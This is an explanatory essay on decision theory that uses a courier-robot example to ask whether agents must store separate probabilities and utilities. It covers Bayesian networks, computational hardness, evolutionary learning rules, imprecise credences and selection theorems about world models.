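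The new wheels are a bigger problem for this courier. By then it has switched to the long path, so it won't discover that wet trips on the short path have improved unless it sometimes takes a lower-scoring path. A calculating courier can switch as soon as someone tells it about the wheels. Psychologists use a related contrast to distinguish goal-directed action from habit in animals.

Training can also use numbers that the finished agent doesn't need. Many methods learn values alongside the policy to measure whether an action turned out better than expected. After training, an engineer can delete the values without changing the policy's choices. So an agent may not contain expected utilities even if its designer used them to produce it.

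### Two quadrillion numbers

The calculating courier needed few numbers because it had only two kinds of weather to consider. The robot with 50 propositions in Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* needs 2⁵⁰ probabilities and 2⁵⁰ utilities, or more than two quadrillion numbers. One probability for each proposition isn't enough in general, because the probability that two propositions are both true doesn't follow from their separate probabilities. If rain and a crowded park each have a probability of 0.3, the probability of both could be anything from 0 to 0.3.

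Some shortcuts depend on what the robot values. If it cares about only 20 of the 50 propositions, it needs 2²⁰ utilities, or just over a million. If its utilities are also additive, meaning that the value of one thing doesn't depend on the others, it needs only 40. That is two for each proposition, one if it's true and one if it's false. Utilities may be additive for parcels going to different customers, but not for two parcels that contain the left and right shoes of a pair.

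Other shortcuts depend on what the robot assumes about the world. Full independence reduces the probabilities to 50, but it assumes that learning about one proposition never changes the probability of another, which is rarely plausible for all 50. A Bayesian network makes a weaker assumption. It is a diagram with arrows from each proposition to those that depend on it directly, and the robot stores each proposition's probability for every combination of truth values of the propositions with arrows to it.

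In Schwarz's example, warm weather makes it more likely that a window is open and that there are people on the street. Suppose it is warm with probability 0.5. The window is open with probability 0.8 if it is warm and 0.2 if it isn't, and there are people on the street with probability 0.9 if it is warm and 0.3 if it isn't. The probability that it is warm, the window is open and there are people on the street is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the robot can work out the probability of every other combination in the same way. An open window raises the probability of people on the street from 0.6 to 0.78, but only because it is evidence of warm weather. Once the robot knows whether it is warm, learning whether the window is open doesn't change the probability that there are people on the street.

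This network needs five numbers instead of seven. The saving is much greater with 50 propositions. If each has at most three direct influences, 400 probabilities are enough. But the network gives wrong answers if an important arrow is missing. For example, if people close their windows when the street is noisy, the window and the crowd are correlated even when the robot knows the temperature.

| Shortcut | What it assumes | Numbers needed |
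|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2⁵⁰ − 1 probabilities and 2⁵⁰ utilities |
| Limited concerns | Only 20 propositions matter to the robot | 2²⁰ utilities |
| Additive utility | The value of each of the 20 doesn't depend on the others | 40 utilities |
| Full independence | No proposition is evidence about any other | 50 probabilities |
| Bayesian network | Each proposition has at most three direct influences | At most 400 probabilities |

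Planning over time greatly increases the number of possibilities again. With 100 possible states at each moment, there are 100¹⁰ possible histories of ten moments. Designers usually make the Markov assumption, that each state depends only on the one before. If the probabilities of moving from one state to another also stay the same throughout, 9,999 probabilities are enough to determine the probability of every history. Designers often also assume that the value of a history is the sum of the values of its states, with later states counting for less. This requires only 100 values and a discount rate.

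All these shortcuts favour separate storage. The world can have a simple structure even if the robot's values don't, and vice versa, so a designer can simplify the probabilities and the utilities independently. A robot that stored a separate product for every combination would still need 2⁵⁰ of them for each act.

### When the answer is slow to calculate

A compact network can still be slow to use. It determines every probability, but to calculate one, such as the probability of rain given today's instrument readings, a robot may have to add up a vast number of combinations. In 1990 the computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved that this task, exact probabilistic inference, is NP-hard. This means that if a method could solve every case in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, similarly fast methods would exist for a huge class of problems, including many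 in scheduling and routing for which researchers have found none despite decades of effort. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

Versions of the task that look easier are also hard. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* (1994) proves that finding the single most probable explanation of some evidence is NP-hard, even in networks of various restricted shapes. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating the probabilities is also NP-hard in general. But these results concern the worst cases. Exact inference is fast in networks shaped like trees, and some other classes of network allow fast approximation.

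A robot might also manage without calculating probabilities. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, a note from the Princeton LIPS machine learning group, points out that, under reasonable assumptions, there are distributions a machine can quickly sample from but whose probabilities it can't quickly calculate. A courier robot that chooses by simulating possible afternoons could draw them from such a distribution. It would simulate outcomes with the right frequencies but have no practical way to calculate their probabilities.

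Utilities can make choosing hard even when the probabilities are given. In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) studies agents that make many related choices at once, such as an investor trading in dozens of assets. Suppose the investor doesn't mind which asset any income comes from. Camara proves that maximising expected utility is then NP-hard unless the investor's utilities are additive, in which case the investor can decide about each asset separately. Additivity is a severe restriction, because the utilities of an investor who cares only about total income are additive only if that investor is indifferent to risk.

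When the choices aren't interchangeable, Camara's results allow limited connections between them. For example, a consumer's need for sunscreen or a winter coat depends on where they live. They can plan their purchases for each possible location and then choose the location. If the connections are too dense, no such shortcut works.

A designer who wants a machine to score well by a given utility function may have to build one that isn't an expected utility maximiser. For many utility functions, Camara shows that no fast method can both guarantee a fixed fraction of the best possible result and make choices that maximise expected utility for any continuous utility function at all. Some fast methods can guarantee a fraction such as a half or two-thirds, but their choices violate the axioms of expected utility theory. These results depend on standard conjectures about which problems are computationally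 hard, but not on how the machine stores its numbers.

### When calculating isn't worth it

Even an easy calculation can lower expected utility. The courier lost half a unit by stopping to calculate, then took the short path anyway. For an ideal agent, calculating is never the best option if the act of calculating itself loses any utility.

A real machine may not know which act has the highest expected utility, even given its own probabilities and utilities, and calculating can then be worthwhile. Suppose a courier has no idea which of two unfamiliar paths is better, but expects their utilities to differ by 4. Choosing at random would lose 2 on average, so it is worth working out which path is better if the effort lowers utility by only 0.5. If the expected difference is 0.8, choosing at random loses only 0.4 on average, so the courier should pick a path without calculating. Some AI systems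 therefore choose to calculate more precisely when more is at stake. Making that choice also takes effort, so at some point the system has to rely on a fixed rule.

The best kind of courier also depends on how much calculating reduces its earnings. Suppose calculating reduces them by half a unit per trip, and the chance of rain is 0.3 for 100 days and 0.5 for the next 100. The calculating courier earns 6.5 a day and then 5.5, while a list courier that nobody updates earns 7 a day and then 5. Both finish with 1,200, but the list courier would finish ahead if the change came later, and the calculating courier would if it came earlier. A courier that stored its probabilities and utilities separately, but calculated only when one of them changed and otherwise followed a habit, would beat both with 1,299.

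### A rule with no beliefs about probabilities

A learning rule can also find the better option without the agent or anyone else estimating the odds. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, imagines an animal that repeatedly chooses between two gambles with unknown odds. Each gamble yields varying amounts of food, and the animal's utility for each amount matches the expected rate of offspring from that amount. As Vromen describes Robson's rule in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, the animal tries the gambles alternately and keeps a running total of the difference in utility between them. When the total passes a critical value in either direction, the animal chooses the gamble that is ahead from then on.

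A courier could use this rule to choose its path. Each pair of trips, one by each path, adds 4 to the short path's lead if the short trip is dry and subtracts 6 if it is wet. With a 0.3 chance of rain, the lead grows by 1 per pair on average. If the critical value is 100, the experiment takes about 100 pairs of trips, and the chance of settling on the wrong path is less than one in 5,000. The courier loses about 100 units by making 100 or so trips on the long path, which is a small loss if it goes on to make tens of thousands of trips.

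Robson proves that, when the choice recurs often enough, a simple rule of this kind is evolutionarily optimal whatever the odds. The animal has no beliefs about probabilities, and its running total doesn't contain enough information to recover them. For example, a lead of 2 could come from two dry short trips and one wet one, or from five dry and three wet. But Robson also proves that any rule optimal for all possible odds must have this same utility function implicit in it, "in a revealed preference sense". That means the animal's choices reveal the function, which is a numerical representation of them. A rule might conceivably meet this condition without storing a utility for each amount of food.

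Vromen doubts that the rule is as simple as it looks, because keeping an accurate running total could strain an animal's memory, especially if the experiment is long and the animal has other things to attend to. Vromen suggests the less demanding rule of repeating the last choice if it was satisfying enough and otherwise switching. A courier that was satisfied only by trips worth at least 8 would take the long path once after every wet trip and then return to the short one. It would average about 6.8, against 7 for the best path. Vromen also complains that Robson assumes the animal already has utilities, when his argument was supposed to explain why they evolved. The memory objection has little force for machines, which can easily store a running total, and the objection about utilities doesn't affect the result that a rule can work without probabilities.

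A more serious limitation for a designer is that the rule stops learning once it has settled on an option. If the rainy season came after the courier had settled on the short path, the courier would keep taking that path and earn 5 a trip instead of 6. The rule is optimal when the odds are unknown but fixed.

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, explain why natural selection might still separate inherited utilities from individual learning. If the chances of finding food in each place stayed the same for many generations, selection could build the right choices directly into an animal. When local conditions change too quickly for that, an animal does better if it inherits its utilities and learns about its surroundings for itself. It will have too few offspring to learn from their number alone. In their example, one option brings two offspring with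 probability 2/3 and otherwise one, while the other brings two with probability 1/3 and otherwise one. An animal that tries each option once and sticks with whichever brought more offspring, or picks at random after a tie, will choose the worse option a third of the time, a mistake that an inherited preference for the better option avoids.

Robson and Robalino say that the individual in the 2001 model learns the probabilities. This is only loosely true. The individual learns which gamble is better, and the probabilities affect what it learns, but it never estimates them.

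Storing probabilities and utilities separately doesn't guarantee that each is correct by itself. Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, discuss a model by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels in which animals misjudge how likely an action is to produce offspring. The best utility for the action then exactly offsets the error. In Korb and Brumley's computer simulation of the model, agents whose utilities offset the error spread through the population.

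A courier could end up in the same condition. Suppose a faulty sensor always makes its credence in rain 0.2 too high. When the real chance is 0.3, it values the short path at 5 and wrongly takes the long one. An engineer who hasn't noticed the fault corrects this behaviour by adding 2 to the utility of every trip on the short path. The addition exactly offsets the error, so the courier chooses correctly whatever the chance of rain. Then another engineer repairs the sensor. When the chance of rain rises to 0.5, the courier's credence is correct, but the added 2 makes it value the short path at 7 instead of 5, so it wrongly takes that muddy path.

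## Which kinds of belief and desire cannot support expected utility maximisation?

People usually describe their beliefs and desires without numbers. For example, someone might think it will stay dry, think rain is more likely than snow, or want to get home quickly but not if that makes the trip any less safe. States like these may not, on their own, give an agent enough to apply the expected utility rule. Some leave gaps that further information could fill, while others conflict with the rule.

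| What the agent has | Choices it can settle | What it would need as well |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing beliefs | Those where one act is best in every state it hasn't ruled out | Probabilities for those states |
| A ranking of events by likelihood | Bets with equal prizes, and some others | Finer comparisons, or preferences |
| A range of probabilities | Those where one act is best at every probability in the range | A way to settle on one probability |
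| Desires with gaps | Those where one act is best however the gaps are filled | Firmer trade-offs |
| Desires in strict order of priority | All of them | No addition helps, because no ordinary utility scale fits |
| Credences that don't add up | None reliably | No addition helps, because some credences must change |

### All-or-nothing beliefs and desires

Suppose the courier can believe that it will be dry, that it will rain, or neither. If it believes that it will be dry and treats this as certain, it values the short path at 10 and the long path at 6, and takes the short one. That is the right choice when the probability of rain is 0.3. When the probability is 0.45, the courier should take the long path, but it may still believe that it will be dry, since that is still more likely than rain.

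No fixed threshold for belief, however strict, solves the problem, because the credence an agent needs before acting depends on what it could lose. MacFarlane (2023), in *Belief: What is it Good for?*, imagines that Sam's lunch is across a shallow ditch spanned by a board. Sam is 99 per cent confident of crossing safely. Lunch is worth 1, and both going without and falling in are worth −1, so crossing is worth 0.98 and Sam should cross. If the board instead spans a chasm and a fall is worth −1,000, crossing is worth −9.01 and Sam should stay put. Sam believes in both cases that the board will get him across, but he should cross the ditch if he has any chance of success and the chasm only if his credence is above about 0.998.

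The philosophers Ross and Schroeder think that beliefs help by simplifying decisions. For example, a traveller choosing between a train and a taxi can ignore the small chance of a strike. MacFarlane objects that the traveller must also notice when the stakes are too high to ignore that chance, which seems to require credences and utilities. A plain belief that rain has a probability of 0.3 would give an expected utility maximiser the number it needs, but that belief would either be a credence or require a concept of probability.

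Plain beliefs are enough to choose an act when one act is best in every state the agent hasn't ruled out. If better drainage made the short path worth 7 in rain, the courier could choose it without any opinion about whether it will rain.

All-or-nothing desires have a similar limitation. An agent that divides outcomes into successes and failures can give them utilities of 1 and 0 and choose the act most likely to succeed. But the courier's outcomes have three different values. If only a trip worth 10 counts as a success, the courier will take the short path even when the chance of rain is 0.9. If a trip worth 6 is good enough, it will take the long path even when the chance of rain is 0.1.

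### Ranking events by likelihood

Now suppose the courier can rank events by how likely they are but knows nothing more about their probabilities. The next order will come from house A, B or C, and the courier must decide where to wait. Waiting at A is worth 10 if the order comes from A, waiting at B is worth 14 if it comes from B, and a wrong guess is worth 0.

| | A | B | C | Waiting at A | Waiting at B |
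|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set of probabilities | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Another set | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 4.9 |

Both sets rank the houses and every combination of them in the same order, with "A or B" the most likely, then "A or C", then "B or C", then each house alone. But the courier should wait at A under the first set and at B under the second.

The ranking does settle some choices, because it implies that A is more likely than B but less than twice as likely. The courier should wait at A if the prize at B is 10 or less, and at B if the prize there is 20 or more. For any prize in between, the better choice depends on probabilities that the ranking does not determine.

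Some rankings fit no probabilities at all. Konek, in *Comparative Probabilities*, describes a set of axioms that the mathematician Bruno de Finetti thought would guarantee a fit. One of them says that if the agent adds the same event to two others that exclude it, their order doesn't change. In 1959 Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found a counterexample with five possibilities. Applied to five houses, a to e, it has the courier make three judgements:

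- d is more likely than "a or c".
- "b or c" is more likely than "a or d".
- "a or e" is more likely than "c or d".

If any probabilities fit these judgements, adding up the three inequalities shows that "b or e" must be more likely than "a, c or d". But de Finetti's axioms allow the courier to judge "a, c or d" more likely. Dana Scott's stronger axiom of 1964 forbids this. It applies when the events in two lists are paired off and, however things turn out, equally many events occur in each list. The agent then can't regard every event in one list as at least as likely as its partner in the other, and some as more likely.

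### Can comparisons supply the missing ratios?

Comparativism about credence is the view that comparative beliefs are basic and numerical credences are derived from them. Zynda holds a version of this view, on which only the order of credences is real. Comparativists can reply that the courier's ranking includes too few comparisons. If the courier also compared each house with draws from a thousand tickets, its ranking could fix the probabilities almost exactly.

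A small ranking can also be enough to fix the probabilities if it divides the possibilities into equally likely parts. If the courier ranks A level with "B or C", and B level with C, the probabilities must be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Elliott shows that this method works whenever the agent can reach every possibility by repeatedly dividing events into equally likely parts. The original ranking of the three houses has no ties, so the courier can't use this method.

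Another option is to add conditional comparisons. The courier can compare its confidence in A, given that the order comes from A or B, with its confidence in B, given that it comes from B or C. These are 0.60 and about 0.55 on the first set of probabilities, and about 0.53 and 0.58 on the second, so the comparison distinguishes the two sets.

However, conditional comparisons of probability don't always determine which option has the higher expected utility. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* describes two sets of probabilities for three events, (4/8, 3/8, 1/8) and (5/10, 4/10, 1/10), that agree on every conditional comparison but lead to different choices. On the first set, a prize of 2 on the middle event is worth 0.75, less than a prize of 7 on the last event, which is worth 0.875. On the second set, the prize on the middle event is worth more, at 0.8 compared with 0.7.

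Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proposed a richer ranking, which compares quantities as well as events. Konek gives the example of a travel agent who expects more travellers to visit Hawaii than Acapulco but has no exact estimate for either. The courier could similarly compare a quantity that is 10 if the order comes from A with one that is 14 if it comes from B. That comparison would settle where to wait, but it is close to comparing expected utilities. Elliott also finds some of the required comparisons hard to interpret, such as those that involve adding three copies of "there are dogs" to five copies of "most roses are red".

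Elliott thinks preferences provide a better explanation of the ratios. If the courier is indifferent between a prize of 10 on A and a prize of 15 on B, the courier must be 1.5 times as confident in A as in B. Probabilities of 0.45 and 0.30 fit this, but 0.40 and 0.35 do not. Elliott compares confidence to density. Joining two identical blocks doesn't make a block twice as dense, so density ratios get their meaning from how density relates to mass and volume. Similarly, ratios of confidence can get their meaning from how confidence combines with utility in decisions.

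This explanation means that comparative beliefs may not be enough by themselves, though it doesn't reduce confidence to preference. The Zen monk has no preferences and so no rates of exchange, but Elliott could again appeal to the preferences the monk would have if he wanted something.

### Ranges of probability

Suppose the courier has poor evidence about the weather, and its credence in rain covers the whole range from 0.2 to 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a state to a committee whose members each have a precise probability. The members value the short path at between 5 and 8, depending on their probability for rain, and the long path at 6, so some favour the short path and others the long one. If the long path were worth only 4, they would all favour the short one.

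*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares several rules for choosing in such cases. To see how they differ, suppose the courier can also take a woodland path that is worth 7 in dry weather and 4 in rain.

| Path | Rain at 0.2 | Rain at 0.4 | Rain at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Long | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Woodland | 6.4 | 5.8 | 5.5 |

- Γ-maximin selects the act whose lowest expected utility is highest. This is the long path.
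- Γ-maximax selects the act whose highest expected utility is highest. This is the short path.
- E-admissibility permits any act that is best at some probability in the range. It permits the short and long paths but excludes the woodland path, because one of the others is always better.
- Maximality excludes an act only if some single alternative is better at every probability. It permits all three, because the woodland path beats the long one at 0.2 and the short one at 0.5.

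All four rules agree with expected utility theory when the range shrinks to a single probability, but they can depart from it when the range is wider. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues consider an event with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. One bet pays 1 if the event happens, another pays 1 if it doesn't, and a third option pays 0.4 either way. Γ-maximin selects the third option, although at every probability in the range one of the bets has an expected value of at least 0.5.

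Daniel Ellsberg described a pattern of choices that shows the departure more clearly. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Someone who maximises expected utility would have to give blue a probability below 1/3 to have the first preference and above 1/3 to have the second. The pattern also violates the sure-thing principle, because the two bets in each pair pay the same if the marble is yellow.

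Γ-maximin produces this pattern because the lowest probability of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow". An agent that follows Γ-maximin therefore isn't maximising expected utility for any fixed probabilities. E-admissibility is closer to expected utility theory, since each permitted choice maximises expected utility at some probability in the range. But the agent may use a different probability for its next choice, so E-admissibility also permits Ellsberg's pattern.

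*Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) uses two bets, offered one after the other, to argue against all imprecise credences. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a version in which an agent's credence in some claim ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. One bet wins £1.40 if the claim is true and loses £1 if it is false, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a gain of 40p. If the agent cares only about money, and equally about each penny, any precise credence leads it to take at least one bet, because the bets' expected values add up to 40p. But E-admissibility and maximality allow the agent to refuse each bet when it is offered, and Γ-maximin requires this, since each bet has a lowest expected value of −52p.

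An agent that considered the bets together could see that taking both is better than taking neither, but it could do this only if it knew the second bet was coming. Chandler replies that at least one kind of imprecise model satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle, and that Elga gives no reason to insist on the stronger one. *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* offers a decision theory for sets of probabilities that is also meant to answer Elga.

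The courier could instead use the midpoint of its range, 0.35, and value the short path at 6.5. It would then maximise expected utility at that moment, but it wouldn't learn as an agent with a credence of 0.35 should. If it saw dark clouds, which are four times as common on wet days as on dry ones, its new range would be 0.5 to 0.8, with a midpoint of 0.65. A precise credence of 0.35 would have risen to about 0.68.

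Very wide ranges of probability may prevent learning entirely. Schwarz imagines an urn with two balls, one white and the other either white or red. An agent's probability that the other ball is white covers the whole range from 0 to 1. However many times the agent draws a white ball and puts it back, updating every probability in the range leaves the range unchanged. A range from 0.2 to 0.5 would rise to between 1/3 and 2/3 after the agent drew one white ball.

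### Desires with gaps and desires with priorities

Schwarz asks whether you would rather lose your hearing or your ability to walk. Many people have no preference but aren't indifferent either, which violates the completeness axiom. If the courier has no settled trade-off between speed and clean wheels, the long path's utility might be anything from 5 to 8. Then even if the courier's credence in rain is exactly 0.3, which gives the short path an expected utility of 7, maximising expected utility doesn't settle which path it should take.

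Whether gaps in an agent's preferences rule out maximising expected utility depends on what utilities are. Wedgwood points out in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* that if utilities are real strengths of desire, an agent could maximise expected utility without complete preferences. The courier could have exact utilities but not have formed a preference between some pairs of options. If utilities only summarise preferences, a gap in the preferences leaves the utilities undetermined.

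Desires in a strict order of priority leave no options unranked, but they violate the continuity axiom. Suppose the courier cares above all about not injuring anyone, and considers the value of the trip only when two acts carry the same risk of injury. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, continuity requires that for any three options ranked from best to worst, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

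Suppose a quick safe trip is worth 10 to the courier and a slower safe trip is worth 6. If a lottery between the quick trip and a trip that injures someone carries any risk of injury, however small, the courier prefers the slower trip. If the risk is zero, the lottery is just the quick trip, which the courier prefers. The courier is not indifferent at any level of risk, so no finite utility for an injury can represent its preferences. To make it refuse a one-in-a-million risk, that utility would have to be below about −4 million, and a smaller risk would require a lower number still.

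The courier can still calculate by storing two numbers for each act, the probability of injury and the expected value of the trip, and comparing the trip values only if the injury probabilities are tied. Some theorists count this as expected utility maximisation with a list of numbers in place of a single utility. If the courier can't distinguish risks that differ by less than one in a million, a single utility scale can also reproduce its choices. With trips worth between 0 and 10, subtracting 20 million for an injury is enough.

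### Inconsistent credences and logical omniscience

Suppose the courier's credence is 0.7 in dry weather and 0.5 in rain, but 1 in "dry or rain". As with Maurice's numbers in the ordinary formula, the value of the long path then depends on how the courier divides up the possibilities. If it considers dry weather and rain separately, the long path is worth 0.7 × 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 7.2, more than the short path's 7. If it ignores the weather, the long path is worth 6, less than 7, so the rule gives conflicting answers about which path to take.

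Elliott proves that this problem is general. Unless the agent is indifferent to everything, its credences must be additive for the ordinary formula to give each act the same value however the agent divides up the possibilities. They needn't sum to 1, so the courier's 0.7 and 0.5 would be consistent if its credence in a certainty were 1.2.

The laws of probability also require logical omniscience: an agent must never be more confident of a claim than of anything that follows from it. Real agents fall far short of this. Schwarz imagines offering £100 to anyone who can name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The laws require people to be confident of the answer, 181 and 457, because it follows from simple facts. Hardly anyone would be. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that in chess either one player has a winning strategy or both can force a draw. Two ideal players who cared only about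 winning would therefore agree a draw, or one would resign, before the first move.

An agent that isn't logically omniscient can still maximise expected utility. Suppose the code for a locked gate is the larger prime factor of 82,717. The courier has narrowed it down to ten numbers and gives each a credence of 0.1. It has one attempt, which is worth 10 if the code is right and 0 otherwise. Walking round is worth 6. The attempt has an expected utility of 1, so the courier walks round. It can do this calculation because its ten credences sum to 1, even though nine of the ten numbers could not logically be the larger prime factor. A problem arises only if its other credences conflict with these, for example if it is also 90 per cent confident that 457 is the larger prime factor but hasn't connected this with the code.

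Elliott proposes extending the theory of measurement to such agents by summing the credences of claims that the agent treats as incompatible, whether or not they are logically incompatible. This keeps ratios between credences meaningful while allowing some failures of logical omniscience, though Elliott admits that the range is limited. If the agent is no more confident of a contradiction than of any other claim, the method again requires full logical omniscience.

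### Choosing as if the numbers were there

An agent with only a ranking of likelihoods could still choose as if it had exact probabilities. An engineer could use probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 to work out where the courier should wait for every pair of prizes, then give it the resulting list. The courier would choose A over B in the original example. Another courier with the same ranking, but a list based on 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, would choose B. The difference comes from their lists, not their rankings.

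A constructivist would say that the two couriers have different credences because their preferences differ. Konek describes another view, epistemic interpretivism, on which an agent's credences are the estimates that best make sense of its comparative beliefs, whether or not anyone makes those estimates. In Konek's example, Grandma forms opinions about the weather from a feeling in her bones and the behaviour of the cows. A weather app's probabilities happen to support exactly those opinions, and would make sense of them even if no app had calculated them. On this view, the two couriers have the same credences because their comparative beliefs are the same, although no single set of probabilities fits the choices of both.

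## Does good performance force an agent to model the world?

A courier that follows a list can choose as if it had exact probabilities, but the list covers only the choices its engineer foresaw. A courier that does well at a wide variety of tasks is more likely to have some information about how its surroundings work. Several theorems make this idea precise by showing what an agent must contain, given how well it performs. Researchers call them selection theorems because selecting agents for good performance also selects for whatever that performance requires.

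### The good regulator theorem

The slogan for this idea is the title of Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator is a device that keeps outcomes steady when conditions change. They measure steadiness by entropy, which is 0 if the same outcome always occurs and rises as outcomes become more varied. An optimal regulator keeps entropy as low as possible.

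Suppose the courier carries hot meals in a heated box. The weather may be cold or mild, the heater has several settings, and the outcome is the temperature of the meal. If the courier uses two settings in cold weather and they produce different temperatures, it can lower the entropy of the outcome by always using the one that produces the more common temperature. An optimal courier's responses to cold weather must therefore all produce the same temperature, so it can drop all but one of those settings without raising the entropy. The simplest optimal regulator thus makes exactly one response to each state of the system.

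Conant and Ashby's theorem proves only that the simplest optimal regulator follows a fixed rule linking each state of the system to an action. They count such a regulator as a model, but by that standard so is any policy that responds to the state without randomness. If one heater setting were best in all weather, a courier that never touched the heater would count as a model of the weather. They also concede that an optimal regulator needn't be a model if it is more complicated than necessary.

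Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that the proof also assumes the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, which leaves it nothing to infer. In Wentworth's repaired version, the agent receives information in two rounds. Suppose the courier sees the sky at dawn, keeps something in memory, and receives its orders at noon. The short path is worth 10 in dry weather and 0 in rain, as before, and the orders set the value of the long path.

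If the long path is always worth 6, the courier needs to remember only whether the probability of rain was above or below 0.4. But if orders can give the long path any value from 0 to 10, the courier must distinguish a sky with a 0.2 chance of rain from one with a 0.3 chance. The short path is worth 8 under the first sky and 7 under the second, so the courier should choose differently if the long path turns out to be worth 7.5. For any two probabilities, some order makes the best choice differ, so an optimal courier's memory must distinguish them all. If the courier also remembers no more than it needs, two skies with the same chance of rain must leave it in the same memory state. Its memory states then correspond one to one with the probabilities of rain, however it encodes them.

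This result comes much closer to showing that an agent must store credences. It also gives another reason to keep them separate from utilities, because the courier can't multiply the two at dawn if it doesn't learn the payoffs until noon. But the result holds only if the agent chooses perfectly and uses the smallest possible memory. A courier with plenty of storage could keep a photograph of the sky and consult it at noon. The photograph would contain all the information the courier needs, but it would represent clouds rather than a probability.

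In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) accept that many artificial agents perform tasks without an apparent model. They prove that an observer can still interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as if it had a model. Like the numerical representations in decision theory, this result concerns how a theorist may describe the agent, and it doesn't settle what the agent stores.

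### Reading probabilities off a policy

The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of the world, because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue that any general agent must have a world model. They define a world model as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, which are the chances that each action in each state will lead to each possible next state.

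The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The transition probabilities never change, the agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. A simple goal is to bring about a certain state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. Simple goals combine into sequences, such as reaching the kitchen and then the charging point, and the depth of a sequence is the number of goals in it. A goal can also offer alternatives, and achieving any one of them is enough.

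A goal-conditioned agent has a policy that chooses an action based on a goal and everything that has happened so far. Its failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 achieves it with probability at least 0.72. The main theorem applies to deterministic agents that stay within some failure rate on every goal up to a maximum depth n.

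Such an agent's choices reveal what it knows. Suppose that a trip by the short path leaves the courier's wheels clean with probability 0.7, independently of earlier trips. The owner sets a goal that the courier can meet in either of two ways: leave the depot by the front door and then make ten trips of which at most k are clean, or leave by the back door and then make ten trips of which more than k are clean. Once outside, the courier can't change which result it needs, so its choice of door reveals which result it is more likely to achieve.

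| k | Chance of at most k clean trips | Chance of more than k | Better door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Back |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Back |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Front |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Front |

The owner asks about each k in turn and finds that the courier switches doors at 7. An optimal courier would switch there only if the chance of a clean trip were between about 0.65 and 0.74. The owner can work out this range without opening up the courier or watching it make a trip. A courier with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so its choices would give a rougher estimate. More trips would make the estimate more precise.

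In general, Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can use the policy to estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0, the bound is √(0.5 / 100), or about 0.07. A depth of 101 allows 50 trips, since each trip adds two goals and the choice of door adds one. If the failure rate rises to 0.9, the bound rises to about 0.22, but a depth of 10,001 lowers it to about 0.02. So even an agent that usually fails must have accurate information about its environment if its failure rate stays the same on very long tasks.

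The bound is weak for rare events. If a tree blocks the path on one trip in a hundred, the error at n = 101 and δ = 0 can reach 0.014, which is more than the event's probability of 0.01. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem's conditions without learning that trees ever block the path.

The variety of goals is essential. With 20 states and 5 actions, a policy for one goal that depends only on the current state is a list of 20 actions. There are 5²⁰ such lists, so 47 bits are enough to specify any one of them. The environment may have 1,900 independent transition probabilities, and 47 bits can't hold even rough values for all of them.

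### Agents with only immediate goals

Richens and colleagues also prove that some optimal agents needn't have a world model. Their second theorem concerns myopic agents, whose goals must all be achieved by the next step. An observer can't use an optimal myopic agent's policy to narrow down any transition probability.

The proof uses an environment where every action has the same effects, so any choice is optimal, whatever the probabilities are. This means that for any myopic agent's policy, and any value from 0 to 1 for a particular transition probability, the policy is optimal in some environment with that value. If the courier always takes the short path when its goal is to have clean wheels after one trip, we learn that the short path is at least as likely as the long one to keep them clean. But both chances might be 0.9, or both might be 0.01.

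Immediate choices can reveal a probability. Savage's method obtains probabilities from single choices by comparing events with draws from many equally likely tickets. The myopic agent's goals include no such comparison. In the longer goals, repeated trips serve the same purpose as the tickets, because the observer can use the count of clean trips in ten as a scale.

### New goals and new surroundings

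An agent that can pursue new goals in a familiar environment may still perform badly when the environment changes. In 2024 Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what in the environment.

Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to such changes requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose rain and open umbrellas nearly always occur together in the park. A courier that knows how often each combination follows each of its actions can plan for any goal there without knowing which causes the other. But if a film crew hands out umbrellas on a dry day, a courier without this causal knowledge may see them and wrongly expect mud.

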